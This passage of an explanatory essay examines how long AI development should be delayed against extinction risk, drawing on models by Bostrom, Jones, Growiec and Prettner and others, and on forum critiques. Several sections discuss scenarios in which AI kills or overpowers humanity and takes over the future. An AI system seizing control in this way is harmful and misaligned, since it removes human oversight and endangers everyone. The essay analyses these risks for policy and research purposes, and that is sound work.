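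(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time that the person can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow. Bostrom finds the value of t that makes the total as large as possible:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, people should launch immediately.

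If launching today carries a 20 per cent risk and the rate of safety progress, r, is 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about three and a half months. With the same values and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the impersonal model gave a best wait of about 30 years.

| Risk of launching today | Best wait for people alive today | Best wait on the impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
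| 20% | 3.5 months | 30 years |
| 50% | 9.5 years | 39 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 44 years |

On the impersonal view, a year of waiting loses a thousandth of the future, because civilisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending that year. In Bostrom's model, an average person has a one-in-forty chance of dying that year and missing the future altogether. This loss is 25 times as large, so it justifies ending the wait at a much higher level of risk. People alive today should launch once the risk falls to about 19 per cent, whereas on the impersonal view humanity should wait until it is about 1 per cent.

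At a risk of 19 per cent, the gains and losses from waiting another year are equal. Safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, which would add about 27 years of expected life, and the person would also live through most of the year. But the person would have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during the wait, which would reduce expected life by about 28 years.

Bostrom's own table gives a wait of eight months for the 20 per cent case. In that table, a rate of 10 per cent means the risk falls by exactly a tenth each year, which corresponds to an r of 10.5 per cent. This small difference in r more than doubles the wait because 20 per cent is only just above the level at which people should launch immediately.

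### Are the deaths spread evenly?

Bostrom's model uses a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the right average lifespan but places too many deaths in the next few years. At present, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Most people now alive will die several decades from now, when they are old.

This matters a great deal for short delays. If we put a death rate of 0.75 per cent into the formula instead of 2.5 per cent, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk rises from three and a half months to more than 11 years. The true figure would be slightly lower, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, and it would still be far below the impersonal model's 30 years. This sensitivity to the death rate supports Bostrom's advice to readers of the forum version not to fixate on the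 specific numbers.

The best wait also differs from person to person. By Bostrom's formula, at a 20 per cent risk, someone with sixty years left to live does best if launch is delayed by nearly four years, while someone with ten years left does best with an immediate launch, even at a risk of 49 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so another year of waiting is no more dangerous for them than a year lived after superintelligence. On grounds of lifespan alone, they have no reason to hurry until middle age.

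### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next considers people who value benefits less the further away they are. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success makes a person's future less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest tolerable risk falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. Discounting therefore favours a longer wait, because people have less to gain from a successful launch but nearly as much to lose from an early death.

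A better life after launch has the opposite effect. If life after launch were twice as good as life now, every year of waiting would also postpone that improvement. But this effect is limited, because even if life after launch were infinitely good, people would still want the best chance of reaching it. With discounting at 3 per cent and safety work removing a tenth of the risk each year, they should wait whenever the risk is above about 34 per cent.

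The effect of the discount rate depends on how good life is after launch. If life is no better than it is now, a higher rate lengthens the best wait. But if it is twice as good, a higher rate also gives a reason to launch sooner, because it lowers the present value of a delayed improvement. In that case, with a launch risk of 50 per cent, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

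Finally, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom represents this caution with a formula from health economics, in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Under this formula, with no time discounting, 1,400 years are about 14 times as valuable as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This lengthens most waits slightly.

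The table shows Bostrom's results when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
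| Caution about risking one's life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The adjustments partly cancel out. The best wait is much longer only when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly. Under the last row's assumptions, if the initial risk were 95 per cent and safety work removed 1 per cent of it each year, the best wait would be 46 years. If safety did not improve at all, people should either launch immediately or never launch, depending on the risk.

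### A pause once the system exists

The calculations so far treat a year of safety research as equally useful whenever it happens. Bostrom expects it to be most useful just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they fully deploy it, because researchers can then test the real system in confinement and use it to speed up their work. He calls this burst of progress a "safety windfall".

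In his main scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 or 10 per cent for the next five years, and 2 per cent after that. If the system were ready today with a 20 per cent risk, the best pause would be about 16 months, which would cut the risk almost in half, to about 10 per cent. If the risk were 80 per cent, the best pause would be a little over six years.

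The windfall can also be a reason to reach the pause sooner. Suppose the system is five years away and safety work removes only 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. If the present risk is 20 or 50 per cent, Bostrom finds it best to build the system immediately and then pause for 16 months. If it is 80 per cent, it is better to wait the five years and then pause for about two more. He summarises the paper as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

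These results depend on rates that Bostrom chose to illustrate the idea. Nobody has measured a safety windfall, and his best pauses often last exactly 3.6 months, 16 months or 6.3 years because that is when he assumes progress slows. The calculation also assumes that hurrying affects the risk only through the lost years of safety work. If a rush led developers to choose a design that was harder to make safe, building the system early could be a mistake even if the windfall was real.

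#### Launching when the tests go well

A fixed date makes little sense if researchers learn during the pause how dangerous the system is. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests. At the start, the risk could be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the system's chance of failing equals the remaining risk. The tests identify very dangerous systems much better than they distinguish between fairly safe ones, because a system with an 80 per cent risk usually fails, while systems with risks of 10 and 20 per cent both usually pass.

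With testing, the best plan is to launch sooner after a run of passes and later after failures, rather than on a fixed date. In one scenario, this lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, because systems that pass can be launched before the fixed date. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, though never by more than 4 per cent. It helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

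### Priority for the worst off

Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many of them would die before a launch became safer.

Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and the difference in age makes up for only part of that gap.

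The best wait would be much longer if a person who reaches about seventy has already had a full life. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", the old have little to gain from a launch, while the young could lose decades they would otherwise almost certainly have had. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks people associate extra years with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

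That study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it does not settle how much danger the young should face for their sake. A prioritarian could reasonably object that a 20-year-old killed in a failed launch would have had a much shorter life than an 80-year-old who died while waiting.

### Who gets to decide?

A patient who chooses risky surgery risks only their own life. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and considers the omission elitist. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a momentous step, but he does not demand unanimity, since that would amount to a permanent ban.

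Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's model assumes. If people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects most would dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95 or even 1 per cent. Bostrom's defenders might reply that people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström considers this a form of paternalism that could justify killing everyone.

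The AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected on the forum that the analysis puts a utilitarian planner in charge of the patient's operation. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that advisers can still work out the consequences of each option. He added that the processes that determine what happens with AI will probably not be ideal or fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which changes would help.

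This answer defends the calculation but does not address the objection about consent. Someone could accept every number in the paper and still deny that a company or government has the right to impose the risk on everyone else. Bostrom's results strengthen this objection. They imply that people of different ages should want different launch dates, so any single date would expose some people to a danger they would have good reason to refuse.

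Häggström also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way to disown the conclusion by saying that the paper covers only one moral view. Just before the closing slogan, Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the paper's abstract opens with the surgery comparison as a plain statement. On the forum, Bostrom said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He suggested that it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where several moral theories share influence over a decision.

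Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as support for acceleration anyway, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible. Within days, Clark (2026) summarized it in *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although he added in the next line that a pause might make sense near the end.

### Children and later generations

Kulveit also pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world to continue. Bostrom discusses the first wish in the paper and expects its effects to roughly cancel out, because an old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but a young person might want an earlier one for the sake of a parent. This is plausible for people already alive. It does not apply to grandchildren not yet born, because no unborn person has an interest in an early launch that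 could balance the wish to protect them.

The wish for humanity to continue is harder to fit into the model. Oliver Habryka, another critic on the forum, thinks most people care strongly about the future of humanity, and points to climate policies and nuclear waste storage plans with time horizons of decades or centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens and often leave large debts to later ones. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly.

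Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Even a little concern for future generations can make the best wait much longer. One reader recalculated Bostrom's results for people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later. With a 20 per cent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. In every case the reader tried, the best wait was at least four years, though waiting would achieve nothing if safety did not improve.

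Habryka also argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. This is only partly right, because the model would have ruled out gambles with very low odds. If success brings 1,400 years of life, launching is better than never launching only when the chance of success is above about 3 per cent. But the model would have supported a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of success, and a few of those would probably have ended human history before any of us were born.

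Counting only the living does not lead to endless delay in Bostrom's basic model, as long as safety improves. If the best wait today is three years, redoing the calculation in three years for the people alive then would not add another three. The risk at which people should launch stays the same, and by then the actual risk would have fallen to that level.

Bostrom told Kulveit that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk. He had planned to include that analysis in the paper but left it for future work, which he warns in the forum version "might never get done". It does not appear to have come out since. In October 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* still cited version 1.0 of the working paper, which covers only existing people.

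### Would everyone live longer?

The case for haste assumes that superintelligence would bring longer lives to everyone, and that nothing else would do so in time. Several commenters questioned both assumptions. If only a rich minority got the treatments, the average person would gain much less. Suppose a tenth of people gained a life expectancy of 1,400 years and everyone else's stayed at 40. If the choice were between building superintelligence now and never building it, the highest tolerable risk would fall from 97 per cent to 77 per cent. If only one person in a hundred benefited, it would fall to 25 per cent.

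Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, and Bostrom acknowledges that this could justify a much later launch. If researchers were about to slow ageing by 90 per cent, for example, a 50-year wait would expose people to less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. One critic objected that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in detail and works out the effect of such a medical breakthrough, but never estimates how likely the breakthrough is. The criticism is fair, because even a moderate chance of a breakthrough within twenty years would give younger people a good reason to wait.

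Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a later launch better for existing people, but said it has been slow so far. Others suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present techniques already preserve people well enough, but very few people sign up. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which would be another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

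The model also counts every failure as immediate death for everyone. Bostrom notes that some people might survive even if a superintelligence did not share human goals, which would raise the tolerable risk of such a failure. Commenters on the forum feared a fate worse than death, in which a few powerful people might control the system and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If one failure in ten led to 1,400 years of life as bad as the successful outcome would be good, the highest tolerable risk in the simple model would be 88 per cent. If half of all failures did, it would be 65 per cent.

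### Waiting after ageing is cured

Existing people would lose far less from a delay after an intelligence explosion than from one before it, if medicine had already improved. In the basic formula, the case for launching sooner depends on how much a launch would lower the death rate. If people were already as safe from disease and ageing as a successful launch could make them, launching would not lower the death rate at all, and waiting would be worthwhile for as long as it made the next step any safer.

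People might still want the other benefits of going ahead. Bostrom tests this with a system that is ready today and has a 50 per cent risk, assuming that life would be twice as good after full deployment. If the death rate fell to 1/1,400 as soon as the pause began, the best pause would lengthen from 16 months to a little over six years at a 3 per cent discount rate, and would be about 15 years at 1.5 per cent. If near-superintelligent systems instead made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause for a system with a 20 per cent risk would shorten from 16 months to less than seven months.

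## What do economic models say about trading extinction risk for faster growth?

Bostrom measures the benefit of superintelligence mainly in extra years of life, while economists more often start with income. They imagine a planner who wants to maximise people's total well-being, and ask how large a chance of extinction the planner should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and on how much less weight the planner gives to later well-being.

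### How much risk is a higher income worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent each year it runs, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep the income they have gained.

In one model, another year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of human extinction. The trade is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. For Americans the ratio is about six, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 on standard estimates and average consumption is about $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money is less useful to them and they have more to lose by dying.

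How fast well-being rises with consumption depends on a number economists call γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being can never pass a ceiling, however rich people become.

With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, but humanity would have a one-in-three chance of dying out in that time. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the danger were 2 per cent a year, the average American should not run the AI for either value of γ, because the limit would fall from ten to five and a year of life is already worth six. Jones made up both danger figures to show how sensitive the answer is.

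Poorer people would accept more extinction risk. With γ at 2 and a risk of 2 per cent a year, someone with half the average American's consumption should want to run the AI until their consumption reached about 86 per cent of the current American average.

### What if AI also lengthens lives?

In a second version of the model, people either adopt AI and face the whole risk at once, or never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

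| γ | Consumption grows 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, a year of life is worth 6 units today on Jones's scale and can never be worth more than 7. The model discounts later years at an effective rate of 2 per cent a year, which includes the chance of dying. Adding up all future years gives 325 units without AI, about 342 with faster growth, and only 350 even with infinite wealth. The planner should therefore accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 per cent, for the faster growth.

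Halving the death rate raises the total to 458, because more people are alive to enjoy each later year. Unlike the value of income, this benefit has no ceiling. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Longer lives account for most of the change in the table. Even with no extra growth, the planner would accept an extinction risk of about 26 per cent to halve the death rate.

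Part of that benefit goes to people who do not exist yet. The birth rate in the model stays constant, so fewer deaths mean a larger population, and the planner counts everyone in it. In this model, as in Bostrom's, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones acknowledges that a planner who thought extinction was worse would accept less risk.

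### What a year's delay costs in this model

The limits in the table apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that waiting may be better while the risk can still be lowered, and his figures can help us calculate how much a delay would have to lower the risk to be worthwhile.

Suppose γ is 2, AI would bring 10 per cent growth and halve the death rate, and launching it today carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The planner would rather launch today than never, but would prefer to wait a year if that lowered the risk to about 9.5 per cent, or two years if that lowered it to about 9.1 per cent. The planner would therefore accept roughly two years of delay to cut the risk by one percentage point. That is far less than the 10,000 years that would be acceptable in an undiscounted million-year future, but it could still justify a pause in which safety research made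 good progress.

The economist Tom Houlden added the option of a pause to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*. A coding error affected the original results on pausing. With the corrected code, released in August 2025, a pause of the right length is better than no pause in some cases.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, and γ is 1.5. The planner accepts a one-off extinction risk only below 0.28 per cent. The planner would go ahead with AI that was certain to be followed by extinction only if the extinction were at least 196 years away.

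These growth rates are more favourable to AI than Jones's, so they cannot explain why the highest acceptable risk is lower. Most of the difference comes from how much a year of life is worth relative to income. The results imply that Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the level needed for survival. At that level, people are so close to the ceiling on well-being that unlimited wealth would improve a year of life by only 0.5 per cent, compared with 17 per cent in Jones's model when γ is 2. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Using Jones's ratio in their model, with everything else unchanged, raises the highest acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

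Jones's ratio is easier to defend because it comes from the value of life that American regulators use. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, the other assumption implies that a person could survive on little more than a dollar a year. When γ is 1, utility has no ceiling, so the starting point matters much less. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* then accepts a 45 per cent risk, compared with Jones's 35 per cent.

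The main case also leaves out the possibility that AI lengthens lives. Growiec and Prettner say that reducing other causes of death would favour taking the risk, but that AI could also make those dangers worse. If AI prevented enough deaths to lower the planner's discount rate from 3 to 2.5 per cent, the highest acceptable risk would rise from 0.28 per cent to about 17 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that keeps rising as people consume more. Extinction is then eventually certain, and faster growth brings it closer. They conclude that the planner would never accept such a risk in the main case. This slightly overstates the result, since by a rough calculation the planner would accept a danger that starts below about one in 23,000 a year. If γ is close to 1, the planner would accept one that starts at about 1 per cent a year.

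The actual decision may differ from what a benevolent planner would choose. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company executives to make it, and think these people are unusually willing to take risks. Competition can also lead to more risk-taking. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that if the market is large enough, companies race to build human-level AI even when they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

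### Spending money instead of time

A society could also reduce the risk by paying for more safety work. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that US agencies typically place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person.

The best amount to spend on reducing AI risk also depends on how much the spending lowers it. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1 per cent extinction risk that arrives in ten years. Half of the risk is unavoidable, and spending a year's output would remove half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. Jones also runs 10 million simulations with other values, in which the best share of output averages 8.1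 per cent. In about a third of them, the best amount is zero because the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it.

These figures count only people alive today. If future people together mattered as much as everyone alive today, the best share in the main case would rise from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its output, or more than $310 billion a year.

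Money and time cannot fully replace each other, because some safety work needs both. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a laboratory that first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then follows its original development schedule. Its computing power grows during this delay, so development needs a smaller share of it and safety research can keep the rest. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75 to 8 per cent, while customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. If research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, the cheapest version of the plan starts with 7.5 months of safety work and costs customers 4.1 per cent of that value.

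The model does not assign a dollar value to the danger. But if losing control would kill everyone, then at Jones's value of $10 million per life, cutting the risk from 75 to 8 per cent would be worth $6.7 million to each American. The lost AI services could hardly be worth that much. The two amounts would be close only if the original risk were far lower or safety research reduced it far less.

### Would it be worth slowing down all of science?

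In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks a similar question about science as a whole. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let terrorists design deadlier viruses. Pausing science for a year would delay both the benefits and the dangers. Clancy estimates that the benefits are large, with a dollar spent on science doing about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

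New dangers that could not end civilisation would outweigh the benefits only if they killed at least an extra 0.15 per cent of people each year, or about 12 million at today's population. Clancy compares this threshold with forecasts from a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, debated existential risks. Both groups expected far fewer deaths.

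The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. In one version of the model, using the specialists' forecasts, people should not speed up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present well-being. The superforecasters' estimate of the yearly extinction risk is 140 times lower. If the threshold rises in proportion, it would be roughly 14,000 years. A planner who expects a flourishing future of a million years, and does not discount it, would decide against speeding up science on either forecast.

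Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' forecasts and therefore towards faster science. The result does not apply directly to a pause in AI, because the model covers biological dangers and not those from advanced AI. Clancy leaves these out partly because companies, not universities, now drive AI progress. Stopping science also does not necessarily reduce danger, since faster growth can help people escape existing risks, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue.

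### Learning whether AI is dangerous

Most of these models assume the planner knows the level of risk. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who has to learn how dangerous a technology is. People can learn by using it more widely, which may be impossible to reverse, or by waiting, which delays the benefits.

The company that controls the technology may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best protection against the worst case is a limit on how fast the company may expand, which the regulator raises as reassuring evidence arrives. A company that expands more slowly than the limit does not weaken this protection, because it does so only when waiting might reveal useful information. Like Bostrom's safety tests, this result supports a delay that responds to evidence over one with a fixed end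 date.

### Discounting the far future

Discounting removes most of the importance of a long future. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for about 1/20,000 as much as the same benefit today. An endless series of equally good years is worth only 100 times as much as one such year today, and more than 99 per cent of that value comes from the first 500 years. A civilisation that lasts a billion years is therefore worth practically no more than one that lasts a thousand. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about a year, compared with about four months at 3 per cent.

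The main argument for such a rate is that not discounting the future would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. If millions of years are at stake, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify making the whole present generation poor. People do not live by that principle, and voters would not accept it. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, agree that democratic governments cannot base policy on an argument that requires extreme sacrifice. But they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

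The main argument against discounting well-being is that people's suffering matters equally whenever they are born. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, saving one person today would be better than saving 20,000 people in a thousand years. The economist Frank Ramsey called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

Some discount rates are consistent with that objection. Economists can reasonably discount future money if people will be richer, because each pound will then do less good. They can also discount for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit, but a permanent rate of 1 per cent for that reason alone would mean expecting civilisation to last only about another century. Neither reason shows that a life matters less because it comes later. The demand for extreme sacrifice is a difficulty, but a limit on what people owe to others would address it more directly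 than discounting distant lives to almost nothing.

A planner who discounts the future less may not be more cautious. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 per cent raises the acceptable risk from 34 to 88 per cent if γ is 1, because faster growth keeps adding to well-being forever. If γ is 1.5, the acceptable risk falls from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent, because slower growth would eventually bring nearly all the same benefits.

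Jones finds a similar split. When AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate approaches zero. When AI also halves the death rate, an extremely patient planner accepts a risk of more than 90 per cent, because lower mortality makes the population larger in every later century. This result again assumes a choice between now and never. It also assumes that births keep pace with the larger population, so each year of delay leaves fewer people alive forever afterwards. If physical limits eventually fixed the size of the population, delay would not cause this lasting loss.

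Discounting matters most for a long delay after an intelligence explosion. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, settling the galaxy after a thousand years of deliberation would have to be 20,000 times as good as settling it now to be worth the wait. But for someone who cares mainly about the quality of each life, waiting might sacrifice very little. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a year of life at ten times today's consumption is already within 1.5 per cent of the highest value a year can have.

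## Can we predict that waiting improves the far future, even if AI would outlive humanity?

Someone can refuse to discount the far future and still set it aside, on the grounds that nobody can foresee what a choice made now will do to it. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, takes this position in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), and adds that AI which destroyed humanity would probably take its place. The argument has five steps:

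1. Bostrom's trade-off between safety and speed concerns disasters that would end all intelligent life originating on Earth, as a huge asteroid might.
2. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably keep running. They could build a civilisation of their own and settle space.
3. The victims would then be the eight billion people alive at the time, and the 10²³ or more lives that might come later would still be possible.
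4. Delay also harms people alive today, who die of diseases that AI might cure. An AI able to wipe out humanity would have technology advanced enough to cure ageing.
5. Both sides of the comparison therefore consist of present lives, and the right choice depends on how much risk a delay would remove.

Barnett points out that people do not decide other questions by predicting effects over a billion years. Housing experts have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do over twenty or thirty years. Almost nobody would support a ruinous war because someone calculated that it would do more good than harm over the next billion years.

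### Counting deaths on both sides

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because "nearly a billion" people would die of disease and old age during the decade. That figure is too high, since at 170,000 deaths a day about 620 million people die in ten years, even counting accidents and wars.

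The correction changes neither verdict. Among eight billion people, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The one-year delay would cause about 62 million deaths but prevent an expected 800 million. The ten-year delay would prevent only 80 million expected deaths while causing 620 million. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point prevents about as many expected deaths as 15 months of delay would cause.

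The count assumes that AI would have saved everyone who dies during the wait. Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts this because new drugs take years to be approved and many people smoke or drink heavily despite knowing the danger. Slow approval matters less than it seems, because if every cure arrives seven years after the AI that discovers it, delaying the AI by a decade still delays the cure by a decade. But the count should exclude deaths that better medicine would not prevent.

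Another commenter, Guy Raveh, suggested speeding up specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing the development of language models. Barnett thinks this would give up most of the benefit, because medicine depends on the wider economy. More medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which depended on advances in other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. Barnett expects that the general-purpose AI agents people fear would speed up progress most.

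Barnett also doubts that a delay would reduce the risk much, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer when people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. That history is good evidence about failures that most people survive, but the failure at issue here might leave nobody to learn from it. A commenter added that people find it harder to adapt when a technology changes very quickly, so the same history could support a steady pace over acceleration.

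### Would AI successors make up for the loss?

The replacement argument works best against the narrowest reading of Bostrom's 2003 paper. His later definition of existential catastrophe would include an AI civilisation that filled every galaxy but had almost no value. On the impersonal view, the kind of civilisation that fills the future matters as much as whether there is one.

Some AI disasters would leave no successors. Toby Tremlett, another commenter, gives the example of people using AI to develop a biological weapon before AI systems can look after themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too.

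AI systems that survived might have no experiences. Bostrom called such a future "a Disneyland without children". Barnett replies that there is no good reason to think that only living tissue can support a mind that matters morally. Dylan Richardson finds AI consciousness plausible, though less likely than Barnett does, and thinks conscious AIs could have minds far stranger than ours. For example, an AI might be conscious only in short bursts while it worked on a task, and never form the lasting aims that a civilisation needs. Even conscious AIs with full and lasting lives could use most of the universe's resources for something worthless.

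David Denkenberger objects that Barnett's conclusion holds only if the values of the two futures differ by less than one part in a billion. The table uses a less extreme example to show how much a small difference matters. It adapts the earlier break-even figure for a million-year future by assuming that failure means AI replaces humanity.

| Value of the AI future compared with the human one | Longest wait worth one percentage point of safety |
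|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 years |
| 50% | 5,000 years |
| 99% | 100 years |
| 99.9% | 10 years |
| 100% | None |

So on the impersonal view, the ten-year delay that Barnett rejects would be worthwhile unless the AI future was at least 99.9 per cent as good as the human one.

But the figures in the first column have to be expected values. Denkenberger is right that the two futures are very unlikely to be equally good, but this helps the case for patience only if we can tell which is better. If the AI future were equally likely to be better or worse by the same amount, the expected difference would be zero. Vasco Grilo asks whether dinosaurs would have considered their own extinction bad, even though it may have helped mammals, and eventually humans, to emerge. People may be just as biased when they judge their possible successors.

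People still have a reason to keep control while they are unsure whether AI minds would use the universe better. If they later learned that AI would, they could hand control over, but they could not take it back if AI had already killed or overpowered them.

Guthmann also accuses Barnett of inconsistency, for claiming ignorance about AI's harms while treating its benefits as guaranteed. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Barnett, whose essay compares near-term deaths with near-term cures and leaves out distant effects, both good and bad. It would apply to someone who wanted to hurry towards a galactic civilisation but refused to count the chance of losing it. Barnett is less consistent about AI replacing humanity, because the claim that AI would probably build a civilisation and might settle the cosmos is also a prediction about the far future, and is no easier to check than the claim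 that it would do so badly.

### Effects that later events cancel

Barnett told Denkenberger that preventing an AI takeover today might only postpone one. If humans would lose control anyway, prevention adds a few decades or centuries of human rule but leaves the distant future unchanged. To show that a delay improves the far future, its supporters would have to show that its effects last.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines this problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Experts' political and economic forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, and Tarsney knows of no substantial collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead. Some distant effects are still easy to predict. Someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years. It is harder to find an effect that is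 both lasting and important.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on preventing existential catastrophe would slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. The value of that survival depends mainly on r, the yearly rate of events that would cancel the difference between surviving and not surviving. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from space and take its place.

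The chance that the difference survives for t years is e^(−rt), so r works like a discount rate that reflects only how long the difference is likely to last.

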